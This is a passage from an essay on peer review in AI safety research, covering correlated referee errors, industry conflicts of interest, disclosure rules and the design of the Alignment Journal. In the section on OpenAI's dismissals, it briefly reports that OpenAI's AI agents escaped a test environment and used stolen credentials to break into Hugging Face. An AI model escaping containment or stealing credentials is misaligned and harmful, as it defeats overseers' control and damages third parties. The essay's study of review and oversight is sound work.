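Nobody has measured *r* for referees, because that would require knowing what rating each paper deserved. The nearest available figure is the correlation between two referees' ratings of the same manuscript, which averaged 0.34 in an analysis of 45 studies that Aczel and colleagues cite. Two referees can agree because both recognised good work or because both made the same mistake, and the correlation does not separate these cases. If all of the agreement were shared error, which is the worst case, *r* would be 0.34 and no number of referees would be worth more than about three independent ones. The equal split that Cortes and Lawrence found in the 2014 scores gives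 a worst case of about 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore probably too high for referees from across a large conference. It is more plausible for referees who trained together, write papers together and use one another's tests. Boudreau argues that shared training produces correlated judgments in mature subjects, and that experts diverge more at the frontier of knowledge. This is mildly encouraging for a field as young as AI safety, although a young field can also consist largely of one circle of colleagues.

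Referees who share an expectation could all miss the same error. Boudreau describes a 1977 experiment in which Michael Mahoney recruited 75 behavioural scientists, 67 of whom completed their reviews, and gave them different versions of one paper, with the same methods but different results. Mahoney had also planted a contradiction in the text. About 71% of referees caught it when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only 31% did when the results supported it. The groups were very small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If it is real, referees search less carefully when a paper's results support its hypothesis, and three referees who all find a result satisfying may all stop looking for errors.

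Liu and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to make verdicts less random by giving language models, standing in for referees, a common checklist of points to look for. On the NeurIPS papers, the checklist cut the mean squared error of a single simulated referee's score from 0.82 to 0.21. But it also moved a paper's average score somewhat away from what the pool would have given without it, and enlarging the panel did not remove that bias. At about ten referees, panels without the checklist were as accurate as panels with it. This comparison measures error as distance from the pool's average opinion, so it leaves out the most worrying kind of mistake, a false belief that everyone in the pool holds.

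### Flaws that nobody in the pool is looking for

The formula applies to averages of scores. But only one referee needs to find a flaw and tell the editor, even if the other two miss it. Small panels are therefore better at catching flaws than at scoring papers if the referees miss different things.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that condition matters. Suppose each of three referees catches a serious flaw 40% of the time, near the top of the range in the planted-error studies. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the panel catches about 78% of flaws. Ten such referees would catch more than 99%.

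Now suppose that half of all serious flaws rest on a background assumption that everyone in the referee pool shares, such as the belief that behaviour on a deception test carries over to ordinary use. No referee catches these flaws. Each referee catches 80% of the other flaws, and so still catches 40% overall. An editor who looked at referees one at a time could not tell them from the referees in the first case. But three of them together catch 99% of the other flaws, or about 50% of the total. Adding more referees from the same pool cannot raise the figure above 50%.

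On Longino's theory, the panel would catch more flaws if it included someone who does not hold the shared assumption. Suppose the editor replaces one of the three referees with an outsider who catches only 40% of the ordinary flaws but 30% of those that depend on that assumption. For the deception paper, this might be a psychologist who knows how the trainers of signing chimpanzees fooled themselves. Alone, the outsider catches 35% of all flaws, fewer than either colleague would. But the new panel catches about 64%, compared with 50% before.

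In this example, replacing one of the three specialists with an outsider would improve the panel if the outsider caught more than about 3% of the hidden flaws, even if they caught none of the ordinary ones, because the other two specialists already find nearly everything a third would. In Longino's terms, the paper would have survived criticism from a perspective missing from the pool.

The outsider has to bring different assumptions. If an editor invited a referee from another country or university who had the same training and the same faith in the test, the editor would still be at 50%. Editors also cannot know in advance what share of a field's flaws is hidden in this way, because a flaw can be counted only after someone has seen it.

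### The cost of a more varied panel

An editor might reasonably answer that referees from outside the usual pool know less and make more mistakes, so a more varied group of referees makes review less reliable. In some circumstances this is right.

Choosing the most skilled specialists makes sense when they do not share a false assumption. If referees missed flaws independently, as in the first version of the example, replacing one who catches 40% of flaws with one who catches 35% would lower the panel's total from 78% to about 77%. The loss is small, but nothing offsets it. Dense mathematical proofs often fit this case, since a proof is either valid or not, and someone who cannot read it has little to contribute.

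Replacing a specialist with an outsider can do more harm by adding mistaken objections than by losing expertise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each specialist raises a serious but mistaken objection to 10% of sound papers, and the outsider does so to 30%. Three specialists would together object to about 27% of sound papers, while two specialists and the outsider would object to about 43%. If the editor rejected every paper that drew a serious objection, the mixed panel would lead to the rejection of many sound papers. If the editor first asked whether the authors could answer the objection, the main effect would be extra correspondence.

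So the reply is strongest where standards are settled, mistaken objections are hard to tell from good ones, and a single objection can get a paper rejected. It is much weaker for the dispute over the deception test, where specialists disagree about what would count as evidence and the authors can answer a confused question in a paragraph.

Inexperience also matters less for some tasks than editors may fear. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), 119 young researchers who had never refereed a clinical trial completed an online training module, then each assessed one manuscript using a tool based on a standard reporting checklist. On average, they classified 6.4 of nine items correctly, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual review. The items covered whether authors had reported what they should, which is the easiest thing for a referee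 to check. But if newcomers with a checklist can check reporting, an editor can use scarce specialists for the technical core and still include a referee who doubts the paper's premise.

The usual alternative, a larger panel of the same kind, also has drawbacks. Aczel and colleagues note that editors already struggle to find referees. An editor could not find ten in a subject with only seven qualified people. Wang and colleagues note that existing studies do not establish how many referees would be enough.

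An outsider's report is useless if nobody acts on it. Liu and colleagues compared the points in the NeurIPS reviews with the notes in which area chairs explained their decisions. Points raised by three or more referees reached the note 57% of the time, compared with 6% for points raised by a single referee. Correct points were no more likely to reach the note than incorrect ones. The notes were short, so area chairs may have weighed some objections without mentioning them. But if an objection depends on not sharing the other referees' assumption, usually only one referee will raise it. To benefit from the psychologist's report on the deception paper, an editor would have to judge its argument without waiting for a second referee to agree, and could require the authors to answer it in the published version.

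## Referees who work for or depend on AI labs

In the original example, two of the three referees who approved the deception paper worked for AI labs. Their employment could matter even if both were honest. Longino allows people with a stake in the outcome to take part in criticism, and a community breaks her fourth norm only when money or position determines what it believes. An editor therefore needs to know how a lab's money or position might influence a referee's report, and how much of that influence a conflict-of-interest rule can remove.

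### Four kinds of influence

A referee may have a direct stake in the paper. She might work with its first author, or her team might have built the training method, so a favourable verdict would immediately benefit her colleagues.

A referee's interest in a paper may also be less direct. A referee who owns shares in a lab gains if people come to believe that its models are honest, whoever wrote the paper. A doctoral student who hopes to work there may hesitate to write a harsh report on a method the lab has praised, while a referee with shares in a competitor may be tempted to write one. The Association for Information Systems, a scholarly society, recently reviewed how its field handles such conflicts (AIS 2026). It lists job offers and promotions that might depend on how a referee judges a paper among the warning signs.

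Referees also learn assumptions at work. Suppose a lab employee has run the same deception test before every release for two years, and no release with a low score has gone badly. She may come to treat a low score as proof of safety, even though she has nothing to gain from the paper she is reviewing.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give an example of how a finding can depend on conventions that look ordinary to the researchers who use them. When Meta's researchers studied benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. Meta's joint studies with academics on possible harm to the 2020 US election used the usual threshold of one in twenty and corrected for the number of outcomes examined. One of these studies found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump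 after people left Facebook. The *p*-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The same result would have been significant under the convention used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and a referee who saw either study alone might have found nothing to question.

Selection is the hardest kind of influence to detect, and it works without changing anyone's mind. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner have modelled this process, which they call industrial selection. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain it, scientists already disagree, and a company funds those whose methods tend to give results it likes, without otherwise interfering in their work. The funded scientists publish more and rise to senior positions, and their methods spread.

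An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could change a referee pool. Ten researchers test for deception by questioning a model directly. Ten others hide their questions among ordinary requests, which usually uncovers more deception. A lab funds only the direct questioners, so each of them trains two successors, while each of the others trains one. After two generations there are 40 direct questioners and still only ten who hide their questions. The chance that three randomly chosen referees all favour direct questioning has risen from about 11% to about 50%. If the lab then stopped its funding, none of the 40 would ever have taken its money, and all could truthfully declare no conflict of interest.

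A company may also fund people simply because their methods are good, in which case selective funding improves the field. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this is the reason. On Longino's account, finding out requires criticism of the favoured method from people who use other methods, but selective funding makes those people scarce.

### What the conference rules exclude

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has 2026 rules similar to those of NeurIPS. A shared institution within the past three years counts as a domain conflict, and a close tie to an individual, including "current, frequent, or recent collaboration", counts as a personal one. People may also declare any other tie that would "significantly compromise the fairness of the review process", and may choose to show that declaration only to the program chairs.

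ICML asks people to use domain conflicts "judiciously" and generally to record an internship as a tie to the individuals they worked with. A student who spent last summer at a lab might still referee papers by other people there. NeurIPS is stricter, since it counts even part-time work.

The language-processing conferences have a broader rule. *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest*, from ACL Rolling Review, counts "any other circumstances that could cause a bias in evaluating the paper" as a conflict. ACL Rolling Review's software looks for conflicts by comparing authors' and referees' publications, employers and supervisors. This comparison would not reveal that a referee owns shares or has applied for a job.

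These rules remove most direct stakes. They also remove some career interests, because the company whose success would make a referee richer is often her present or recent employer. But ICML, like NeurIPS, mainly considers referees' ties to a paper's authors, not to its subject. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* bars people from deciding on a paper because of "close ties to the authors", and the conference's definitions do not mention shares, research funding or jobs at a competing company. No conference could reasonably ask referees to declare assumptions they have not noticed, or to work out whether they owe their careers to industrial selection.

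NeurIPS requires far more financial disclosure from authors than from referees. Authors whose papers are accepted must disclose financial relationships from the previous 36 months with any organisation broadly relevant to the work, whatever the amount. Examples include speaking fees, travel money, donated hardware and a place on a start-up's advisory board. The conflict rules for referees contain no similar list, so a professor who receives free computing from a lab must disclose it as an author but not as a referee.

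Longer lists of conflicts would have a drawback. AIS expects some conflicts in any small field, since the person with the right expertise may also have a tie. It asks referees and editors to withdraw wherever possible. If an important conflict remains at publication, AIS wants the paper to declare it as far as possible, even when the conflict is a referee's and not an author's. Readers of the deception paper would then learn that two referees worked for labs, but in a field of seven specialists, its authors would also learn a good deal about who those referees were.

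Withdrawal also leaves a lab's employees free to review everyone else's papers. ICLR requires most submissions to its 2027 conference to have at least one author who will review three or more papers. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. The rule exempts papers by people who have never published at a major venue. So labs that submit many papers usually have to supply referees.

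### What a count found in social media research

Disclosure rules fail when people do not declare their interests. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a field where companies also control much of what researchers need. They collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and looked for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and four companies that own social platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted any funding from a company, collaboration with its employees or job there within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare interests. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

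At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned this from only 20% of the papers. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with a tie.

Only about 21% of authors had any ties, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. But authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had ties, and editors looking for an experienced referee are likely to think of them first.

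The researchers then identified 80 academics who had acted as editors for 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had industry ties. None of the published papers mentioned an editor's ties. About 11% of the papers handled by editors with industry ties were by the editor's own current or recent co-authors, and the researchers found no such papers among those handled by editors without them.

Only 49 of the papers named any referees, 82 people in all. Of these, 29.9% had ties recent enough to disclose. They may have told the editor about these ties, but readers could not learn of them from the published papers.

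Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 79.9% of the 295 papers had an industry tie among their authors, editors or referees, with a plausible range of about 74% to 85%. They started with the 194 papers that had a known tie through an author or editor. For the other papers, they assumed two anonymous referees each, who were as likely to have ties as the named referees.

This last figure measures contact with companies, not influence by them. A paper about X would count if one of its referees had written an article with a Microsoft employee three years earlier. The figure also depends on the 82 named referees being typical. People who agree to be named may have fewer ties than other referees, or may be more relaxed about them.

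Other figures in the study are probably too low. The researchers read editors' CVs where they could, but for authors they relied on publications and public announcements of awards. When they compared the two sources for editors, the public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The study may therefore have missed many authors' funding. This also weakens the finding that editors were nearly twice as likely as authors to have ties, since the researchers searched editors' records more thoroughly.

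Ties to companies were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Industrial selection would produce this pattern if companies preferred to fund research on users' behaviour. The researchers say they cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' interests or chose scientists who already had suitable ones. Either way, referees could do little about the pattern, because they see only papers that have already been written.

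Ties are hard to avoid even for people who study them. Two of the study's four authors declare that Google or Meta paid for their accommodation at conferences, that they gave a paid talk at Amazon, and that Microsoft has supported their research centre.

AI safety resembles social media research in ways that should worry an editor. Companies control systems that outsiders want to study, they pay some of those outsiders, and a few well-known people write many of the papers. Google appears in both fields. But industry ties are often more visible in AI safety. Only 8% of the social media papers had an author employed by a company, while companies accounted for about a third of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues gathered, though their sample was drawn from prominent institutions. Outsiders can also run their own tests on many released AI models, whereas only Meta can run an experiment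 across all of Facebook.

For these reasons, the true share among referees of AI safety papers could be well above or below 29.9%. Conference organisers could count the lab employees among their referees from the employment histories they already use to detect conflicts of interest, but those histories wouldn't show who owns shares in a lab or has a research grant from one.

### Drawing three referees from forty

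Ordinary recusal changes little when ties to labs are common. Suppose a subject has 40 qualified referees. Of these, 18 work for labs, 10 have other ties to labs, such as a grant or a recent job, and 12 have none.

If an editor picked three people at random from the 40, 12 of whom have no lab ties, the panel would be free of ties 2.2% of the time (220 of 9,880 possible panels). In about a third of cases, everyone on the panel would have a tie.

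Suppose the deception paper's author works for a lab that employs six of the 18, and the conflict rules remove all six, leaving 34 people. The chance of an entirely untied panel rises to 3.7%, and the chance of at least one untied referee to 74%. The last row of the table shows what happens if the editor also reserves one of the three places for someone without ties.

| How the editor chooses | All three untied | At least one untied | At least one lab employee |
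|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 40 | 2.2% | 67% | 84% |
| At random, after six colleagues withdraw | 3.7% | 74% | 74% |
| After the six withdraw, with one place reserved | 10% | 100% | 60% |

Recusal works as intended here, since nobody judges a colleague's paper. But it hardly affects whether the panel includes someone who does not depend on the industry. An editor can ensure that it does far more easily by deliberately choosing such a person.

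Editors do not choose referees at random, so their choices could be better or worse than the table shows. They would be worse if editors kept inviting the most prominent researchers and, as in social media research, those researchers were the most likely to have industry ties.

The 12 referees without lab ties also have limited time. If the subject produced 60 papers a year and each needed three reports, the 40 referees would write an average of 4.5 reports a year. Reserving one place on each panel for a referee without lab ties would require five reports a year from each of the 12, only slightly more than the average. Filling every place with them would require 15 each, while the other 28 qualified referees would write none.

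Referees with no ties to AI labs may still share the labs' assumptions, for instance because they use tests the labs designed. By the formula for correlated errors, three such referees who trust the same deception test may be worth little more than one.

### What lab employees can add

Even an editor who could fill every panel from the 12 people without lab ties would have reason to include lab employees, who often know things about AI systems that outsiders have had no chance to learn. Someone who trains large models every day might recognise the deception paper's drop from 200 deceptive answers to five as a sign that the model had learned the wording of the test. Three professors who had never trained such a model might all miss this.

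In the 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree that companies are often best placed to detect harm from their own products. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice damage to workers' lungs. In the late 1970s Exxon had strong evidence of climate change and accurately predicted rising temperatures. But the companies did not tell the public, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues also use these cases to show how firms suppress inconvenient research. Scientists at technology companies usually sign broad confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish.

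Confidentiality limits what an insider can contribute as a referee. Suppose she has seen a similar training method fail in an unpublished experiment at work. She can ask the authors to reword their questions and rerun the test, which may be enough to expose the problem. But she cannot tell the editor why she expects the result to change, so the editor might dismiss a well-founded objection as a guess.

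Competition between labs is another argument for using their employees as referees. An OpenAI researcher who reads a paper from Anthropic has a strong reason to look for its faults, and may have the skill and equipment to find them. She also has a reason to exaggerate them, but the editor can let the authors reply. Competition is less useful against beliefs that suit the whole industry. If every lab used the same deception test to reassure the public, none would benefit from a paper that discredited it, and referees from three competing labs might all be slow to doubt the test.

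Competing labs also draw on the same people. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed, describe their earlier careers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out, with people from across the industry. The NeurIPS rule about recent co-authors exempts perspective pieces, so people who had publicly argued for the same view of what the field should do could still referee one another's experiments.

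Researchers outside the labs have interests too. A professor may have built her reputation on the deception test that the paper uses. A nonprofit whose donors fear a catastrophe may find it easier to raise money when models look dangerous. McIntosh and Hudson Vitale (2023), in *Safeguarding Scientific Integrity*, examined a 2022 special issue of a journal on fertility, pregnancy and mental health, where the suspect ties were political rather than commercial. Five of its 12 referees, two of its three guest editors and two of its 19 authors were active in anti-abortion groups, and eight of these nine people had not declared it.

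The publisher later retracted one of the papers because undisclosed interests had undermined the editorial assessment. McIntosh and Hudson Vitale did not see the referees' reports, so they could not show that any particular judgment was biased. They could investigate only because the publisher had printed the names of the editors and referees.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a university affiliation makes a referee neutral, but it doesn't mean that all these interests cancel out. In the pool of 40, 18 people have employers in the same industry, while the other 22 have no single cause in common. Even if each of those 22 is biased in some way, they are less likely to share a bias. Longino's norm would allow the lab employees to argue their case on any panel, but it would count against a journal if they made up most panels simply because the labs had hired most of the experts.

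### What an employer can do to a critic

Lab employees who criticise a paper may also have to consider how their employer would react. The dismissals at OpenAI give some idea of the risk, although the two sides disagree about what happened and the case did not involve refereeing.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang was a program manager on OpenAI's safety team. Their dismissal became public on 1 October, and a week later they published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

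OpenAI says it dismissed the three after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations without disclosing what they were. The company did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

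The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

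Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and consulted his managers throughout. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three deny leaking information to the press about one of OpenAI's models.

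The public evidence does not show who is right. Only OpenAI knows what its investigation found, and an employer can have legitimate reasons to keep such details private. The three researchers know what they did, but their letter gives only their side, and they have reputations to protect.

Their colleagues have the same incomplete information. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess "where the line is". That uncertainty could discourage criticism even if the company's account is entirely correct. Employees who know that a colleague broke a rule about outside communication, but not exactly how, may avoid contact that the rule allows.

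Referees also communicate with people outside their company, often on subjects where they know their employer's secrets. Suppose an OpenAI employee reviewed a university's paper and concluded that a test her company relied on was worthless. The conflict rules would allow her to review the paper, and its authors could do little to harm her, but her employer could dismiss her. Anonymity would protect her as long as the company did not learn what she had written. The OpenReview leak exposed referees to their employers as well as to authors.

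Anonymity also protects lab employees from their employers, a benefit that the usual arguments about angry authors leave out. If a journal printed these referees' names so that readers could judge their ties, their employers would learn which of them had been critical. An editor can reduce the problem by asking lab employees, before sending them a paper, whether anyone at the company has to approve their reports. If so, the editor should find someone else to judge a test on which the company depends.

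## The Alignment Journal measured against Longino's norms

The Alignment Journal plans to publish referees' names when it accepts a paper, so a lab employee who reviews for it should expect her employer to find out. Readers will also be able to look up where she works. The founders have made other unusual choices about whom they recruit, what they pay, and how much of a review the public sees.

### What is planned and what is in place

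Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published a tentative design for the journal in *An Alignment Journal* on 7 April 2026. The journal then invited selected authors to submit, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open to everyone. Its home page then listed four papers under review and no published ones. Together they needed nine referees and had three. One of the papers is about when people can rely on a panel of AI reviewers even though any single reviewer may be untrustworthy.

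The table compares the Alignment Journal's April design with its home page and with a statement of organisation and scope that the journal issued before it opened to everyone.

| Feature | April design | Home page and statement of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for referees | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper | Referees are paid, with a bonus for being early; no amounts |
| Public account of the review | A "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper | The same, now usually called a "review summary" |
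| Self-nomination | Anyone may offer to review a listed paper | In use |
| Referees' names | Published by default on acceptance, withheld on rejection | No rule given |
| Acceptance criteria and desk rejection | Undecided | Published |
| Appeals | Undecided | The full senior editorial board decides |
| Conflicts of interest | Undecided | No policy given |

The journal may have adopted a conflict-of-interest policy without publishing it. Until it publishes one, authors and readers cannot know which ties would disqualify a referee or editor from handling a paper.

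### Who runs the journal and who pays for it

Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions. For each paper, they usually recruit an action editor to lead the review, a role much like that of a conference's area chair. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations and strategy. Seven advisors can see everything the journal does, but they normally don't handle papers or make editorial decisions.

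The next table counts a person as having a lab tie if their professional biography mentions a job at a company that develops frontier models. The count is a minimum, because biographies seldom mention shares, grants or consulting. It also excludes jobs at smaller AI companies such as Vijil, where Tim Rudner is chief scientist.

| Role | Works for a lab now | Used to work for one | No lab job found |
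|---|---|---|---|
| Senior editors (8) | Benjamin Van Roy | None found | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe |
| Advisors (7) | Marcus Hutter, Victoria Krakovna, Jacob Tsimerman | Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving | Vince Conitzer |

Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind and is a professor at Stanford. Hutter and Krakovna also work for Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman is on OpenAI's safety team. So one in eight of the people who make decisions currently works at a lab, compared with three in seven of those who only advise.

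The journal names no lab among its funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from many donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller amount, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, gives in-kind support. Donors to a pooled fund could still own shares in a lab. When a reader asked about offers of money from labs, Riedel answered that the risk of bias, real or apparent, would outweigh the benefit. Riedel thought that if the journal did accept such money, it would need at least conflict-of-interest rules and a disclosure on every paper written by an employee of the funding company.

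### How a paper would go through

Suppose a theoretical sequel to the deception paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained by the first paper's method will be as honest in ordinary use as it is on tests.

Authors must first post the paper under their own names on a preprint server such as arXiv. The journal doesn't try to hide authors' identities from referees, because its founders think preprints and language models have made this hopeless. If the paper passes the editor's first check, the journal lists it publicly and anyone can volunteer to review it. Editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would any other referee's. Authors may suggest referees, but the editor typically invites at most one of those suggested.

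The journal's developers are also building a tool that uses language models to search for referees. The journal wants it to find people with relevant knowledge who may have few links to the field through citations or colleagues. For the sequel, it might find a statistician who studies when results from one population carry over to another.

The April design includes an example pay scale. A referee would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. The referee would earn another $100 for each week the report arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, a referee who delivered an ordinary report a week early would earn $600. One who delivered an excellent report two weeks early and also wrote the abstract would earn $1,500.

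The founders acknowledge that editors might use referees' fees to reward their friends, and that referees might suspect favourable reports pay better. Many government employees, including most of those at the UK AI Security Institute, cannot accept the fees. The journal would offer to donate their fee to charity, which it admits is a much weaker incentive. This matters because the Institute employs Summerfield and colleagues, who wrote one of the sharpest critiques of research on scheming.

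Referees could use AI as they liked, provided they ticked a box saying so. The journal may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper, but would show it to referees only after they had submitted their own, so that it did not steer them all towards the same points. This precaution is sensible, but if both referees of the sequel ask the same chatbot to check the proof before they write anything, they may both repeat any mistake it makes.

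### The ODYSSEY trial

The organisers tested payment and reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. They offered referees $200 for a useful report or $400 for an excellent one, and $100 more for writing the abstract. With about 2.5 reports per paper, reviewing a paper cost around $850 on average. First reports arrived promptly, but referees were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers had worried that authors and referees would quarrel over the abstracts, but found that they rarely did.

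The Alignment Journal reproduces three of the abstracts. Daniel Herrmann's, on a paper by Abram Demski about updateless decision theory, is the best example of what Longino wants from referees. In this theory, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Herrmann explains the results, then points out that the paper's formal framework treats two copies of an agent who see different things in the same way as one agent who might see either. This suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so the framework is not a neutral way to compare them. Demski had acknowledged this, but readers of the abstract see it before they start on the proofs.

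Another referee, who stayed anonymous, called a paper Aaronson co-wrote "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Someone reading only the authors' abstract would not have learned this.

The trial is weak evidence about how the journal will work. The organisers chose the three examples to illustrate the idea, and all the abstracts were for accepted papers. When they reported on the trial, they had not yet paid the referees or asked for their views on the scheme. They also had no comparison group of unpaid referees, and a conference deadline could explain why the first reports came quickly.

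### Public venues

The journal does well on one part of Longino's first norm, because it explicitly invites counterexamples, refutations of published results, and formal approaches that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Someone who found a gap in the sequel's proof could submit that finding as a paper.

The reviewer abstract also makes some of the referees' criticism public. The founders prefer it to publishing the whole exchange because they think people are more honest in private and few readers want to follow a long argument to the end. But one referee writes the abstract, and she may leave out an objection that only her colleague raised. Liu and colleagues found that such objections seldom reached the area chair's note at NeurIPS. The journal could reduce this risk by letting any referee add a signed paragraph of dissent.

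Rejected papers get much less public scrutiny. The founders concede that a referee could still unjustly get a good paper rejected without anyone learning who did it. Authors can appeal to the senior editors, and may publish the review exchange if they think it was unfair. Submissions are listed, so outsiders can see that a paper was reviewed but never appeared. They can't tell whether the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it unless the authors publish the exchange, which makes the rejection public.

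Naming referees only when a paper is accepted also gives them odd incentives. A referee who recommends a paper will be named if it is accepted, and embarrassed if its proof is wrong. If she recommends rejection and the editor agrees, she stays anonymous. If the editor accepts the paper despite her objections, the authors learn her name, and with only two or three referees they can probably work out which report was hers. A referee who fears the authors therefore has a reason either to soften her report or to press harder for rejection. Editors may grant permanent anonymity in unusual cases. A lab employee who criticises a method her employer relies on would be a good candidate, but she needs that promise before she writes the report.

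### Uptake

The journal's criteria require authors to state caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. If the sequel's theorem assumes that the model cannot recognise a test, the authors would have to say so near the top. Longino's norm of uptake calls for the same openness about doubtful assumptions. The journal's reviewer abstract is also meant to warn readers when the authors have not shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work.

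Authors do not have to endorse the reviewer abstract. If they object to a sentence and cannot persuade the referees or the editor to change it, they may withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes neither the paper nor the abstract. The founders expect this to be rare and want editors to work hard for a compromise. Most authors will not give up an acceptance over a sentence. A threat to withdraw is more credible from well-known authors, who can publish elsewhere and whom a new journal will be reluctant to lose. Their mistakes are also likely to mislead the most people.

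The preprint rule makes withdrawal more harmful. If the sequel's authors withdrew it because a referee had called their main assumption implausible, the paper would remain on arXiv without the referee's warning. The April design allows referees to publish their own comments after a rejection, but it does not specify whether they may do so after a withdrawal. If they could, authors would have much less to gain by withdrawing.

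Criticism that comes after publication has no obvious place beside the paper. The published version is permanent, and the journal's design includes no comment section or regular second review. Someone who found a flaw a year later could write their own paper, but that takes much more effort than the few paragraphs a referee might have written.

### Public standards

The journal states its standards more openly than most. A paper must be correct, add to a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. Thephrase "at least some" helps minorities within the field, since a paper can qualify even if most alignment researchers have no use for it. But only correctness resembles a standard that referees could apply on the field's behalf. Judgments of insight and value depend on the taste of whoever reviews the paper.

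The journal's scope is its largest departure from what the field most needs refereed. The significance of a paper's main claim must survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The sequel would pass this test, because a theorem about a class of models does not depend on any one of them. Editors would probably decline the original deception paper without review. They usually do this with new training techniques judged mainly by their performance, and a fall from 200 deceptive answers to five is a measure of performance.

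The same list of exclusions covers new benchmarks, attacks and defences that do not engage with theory, and tests of what models can do or tend to do, unless the work also offers a theoretical or conceptual advance. Labs' system cards consist largely of such tests. The journal welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading systems, so it does not exclude all evidence from labs. But when a lab argues that a particular model is safe enough to release, most of its evidence is about that model and falls outside the journal's scope.

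The journal has good reasons to start with a narrow scope. Conferences already publish plenty of experiments, and a board of eight can judge only what its members understand. Theory also suits refereeing, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who employs the referee. But that also means the journal will mostly improve review in the part of the field where lab ties do the least damage.

A wide scope would still leave some questions about standards open. The journal's stated aim is to help design a superintelligent AI that shares human values, and it especially invites work that might apply to systems that do not exist yet. Someone who thought this was the wrong way to make AI safe would have to persuade editors who had joined a journal founded on the opposite view. But the board includes people from neighbouring subjects, such as Lazar, a philosopher, and Saxe, who works on neuroscience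 as well as machine learning. They may be quicker than alignment specialists to question the premise.

### Tempered equality

The journal's search for referees outside the usual networks serves Longino's requirement that every relevant perspective get a hearing. Payment probably helps too, since $600 means more to a doctoral student or an independent researcher than to a lab employee on a high salary. A critic of a theorem rarely needs access to a lab's model, so theorems are easier to challenge than experiments.

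Self-nomination could help or harm peer review. The psychologist who doubts the deception test might volunteer for a paper that no editor would have thought to send her. But the authors' friends and rivals have the strongest reasons to volunteer, as do employees of a lab that uses the method. The founders reply that volunteers are probably less biased than the referees whom authors suggest at traditional journals. That is plausible, but an editor still has to tell the psychologist from the friend, and the journal has published no rule on what volunteers must declare.

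If the journal names its referees as planned, readers could check the employers of those who approved a paper, but they couldn't do the same for rejected papers. The journal has promised to publish aggregate data about its process, which could include how many referees work for labs, reported separately for accepted and rejected papers.

Lab employees cannot control the journal through the senior board, where Van Roy is one of eight members. For now the board decides editorial policy by consensus, which in practice may let any member block a change. That protects the journal from being taken over by any one interest, but one or two editors could also delay a strict conflict-of-interest policy they disliked.

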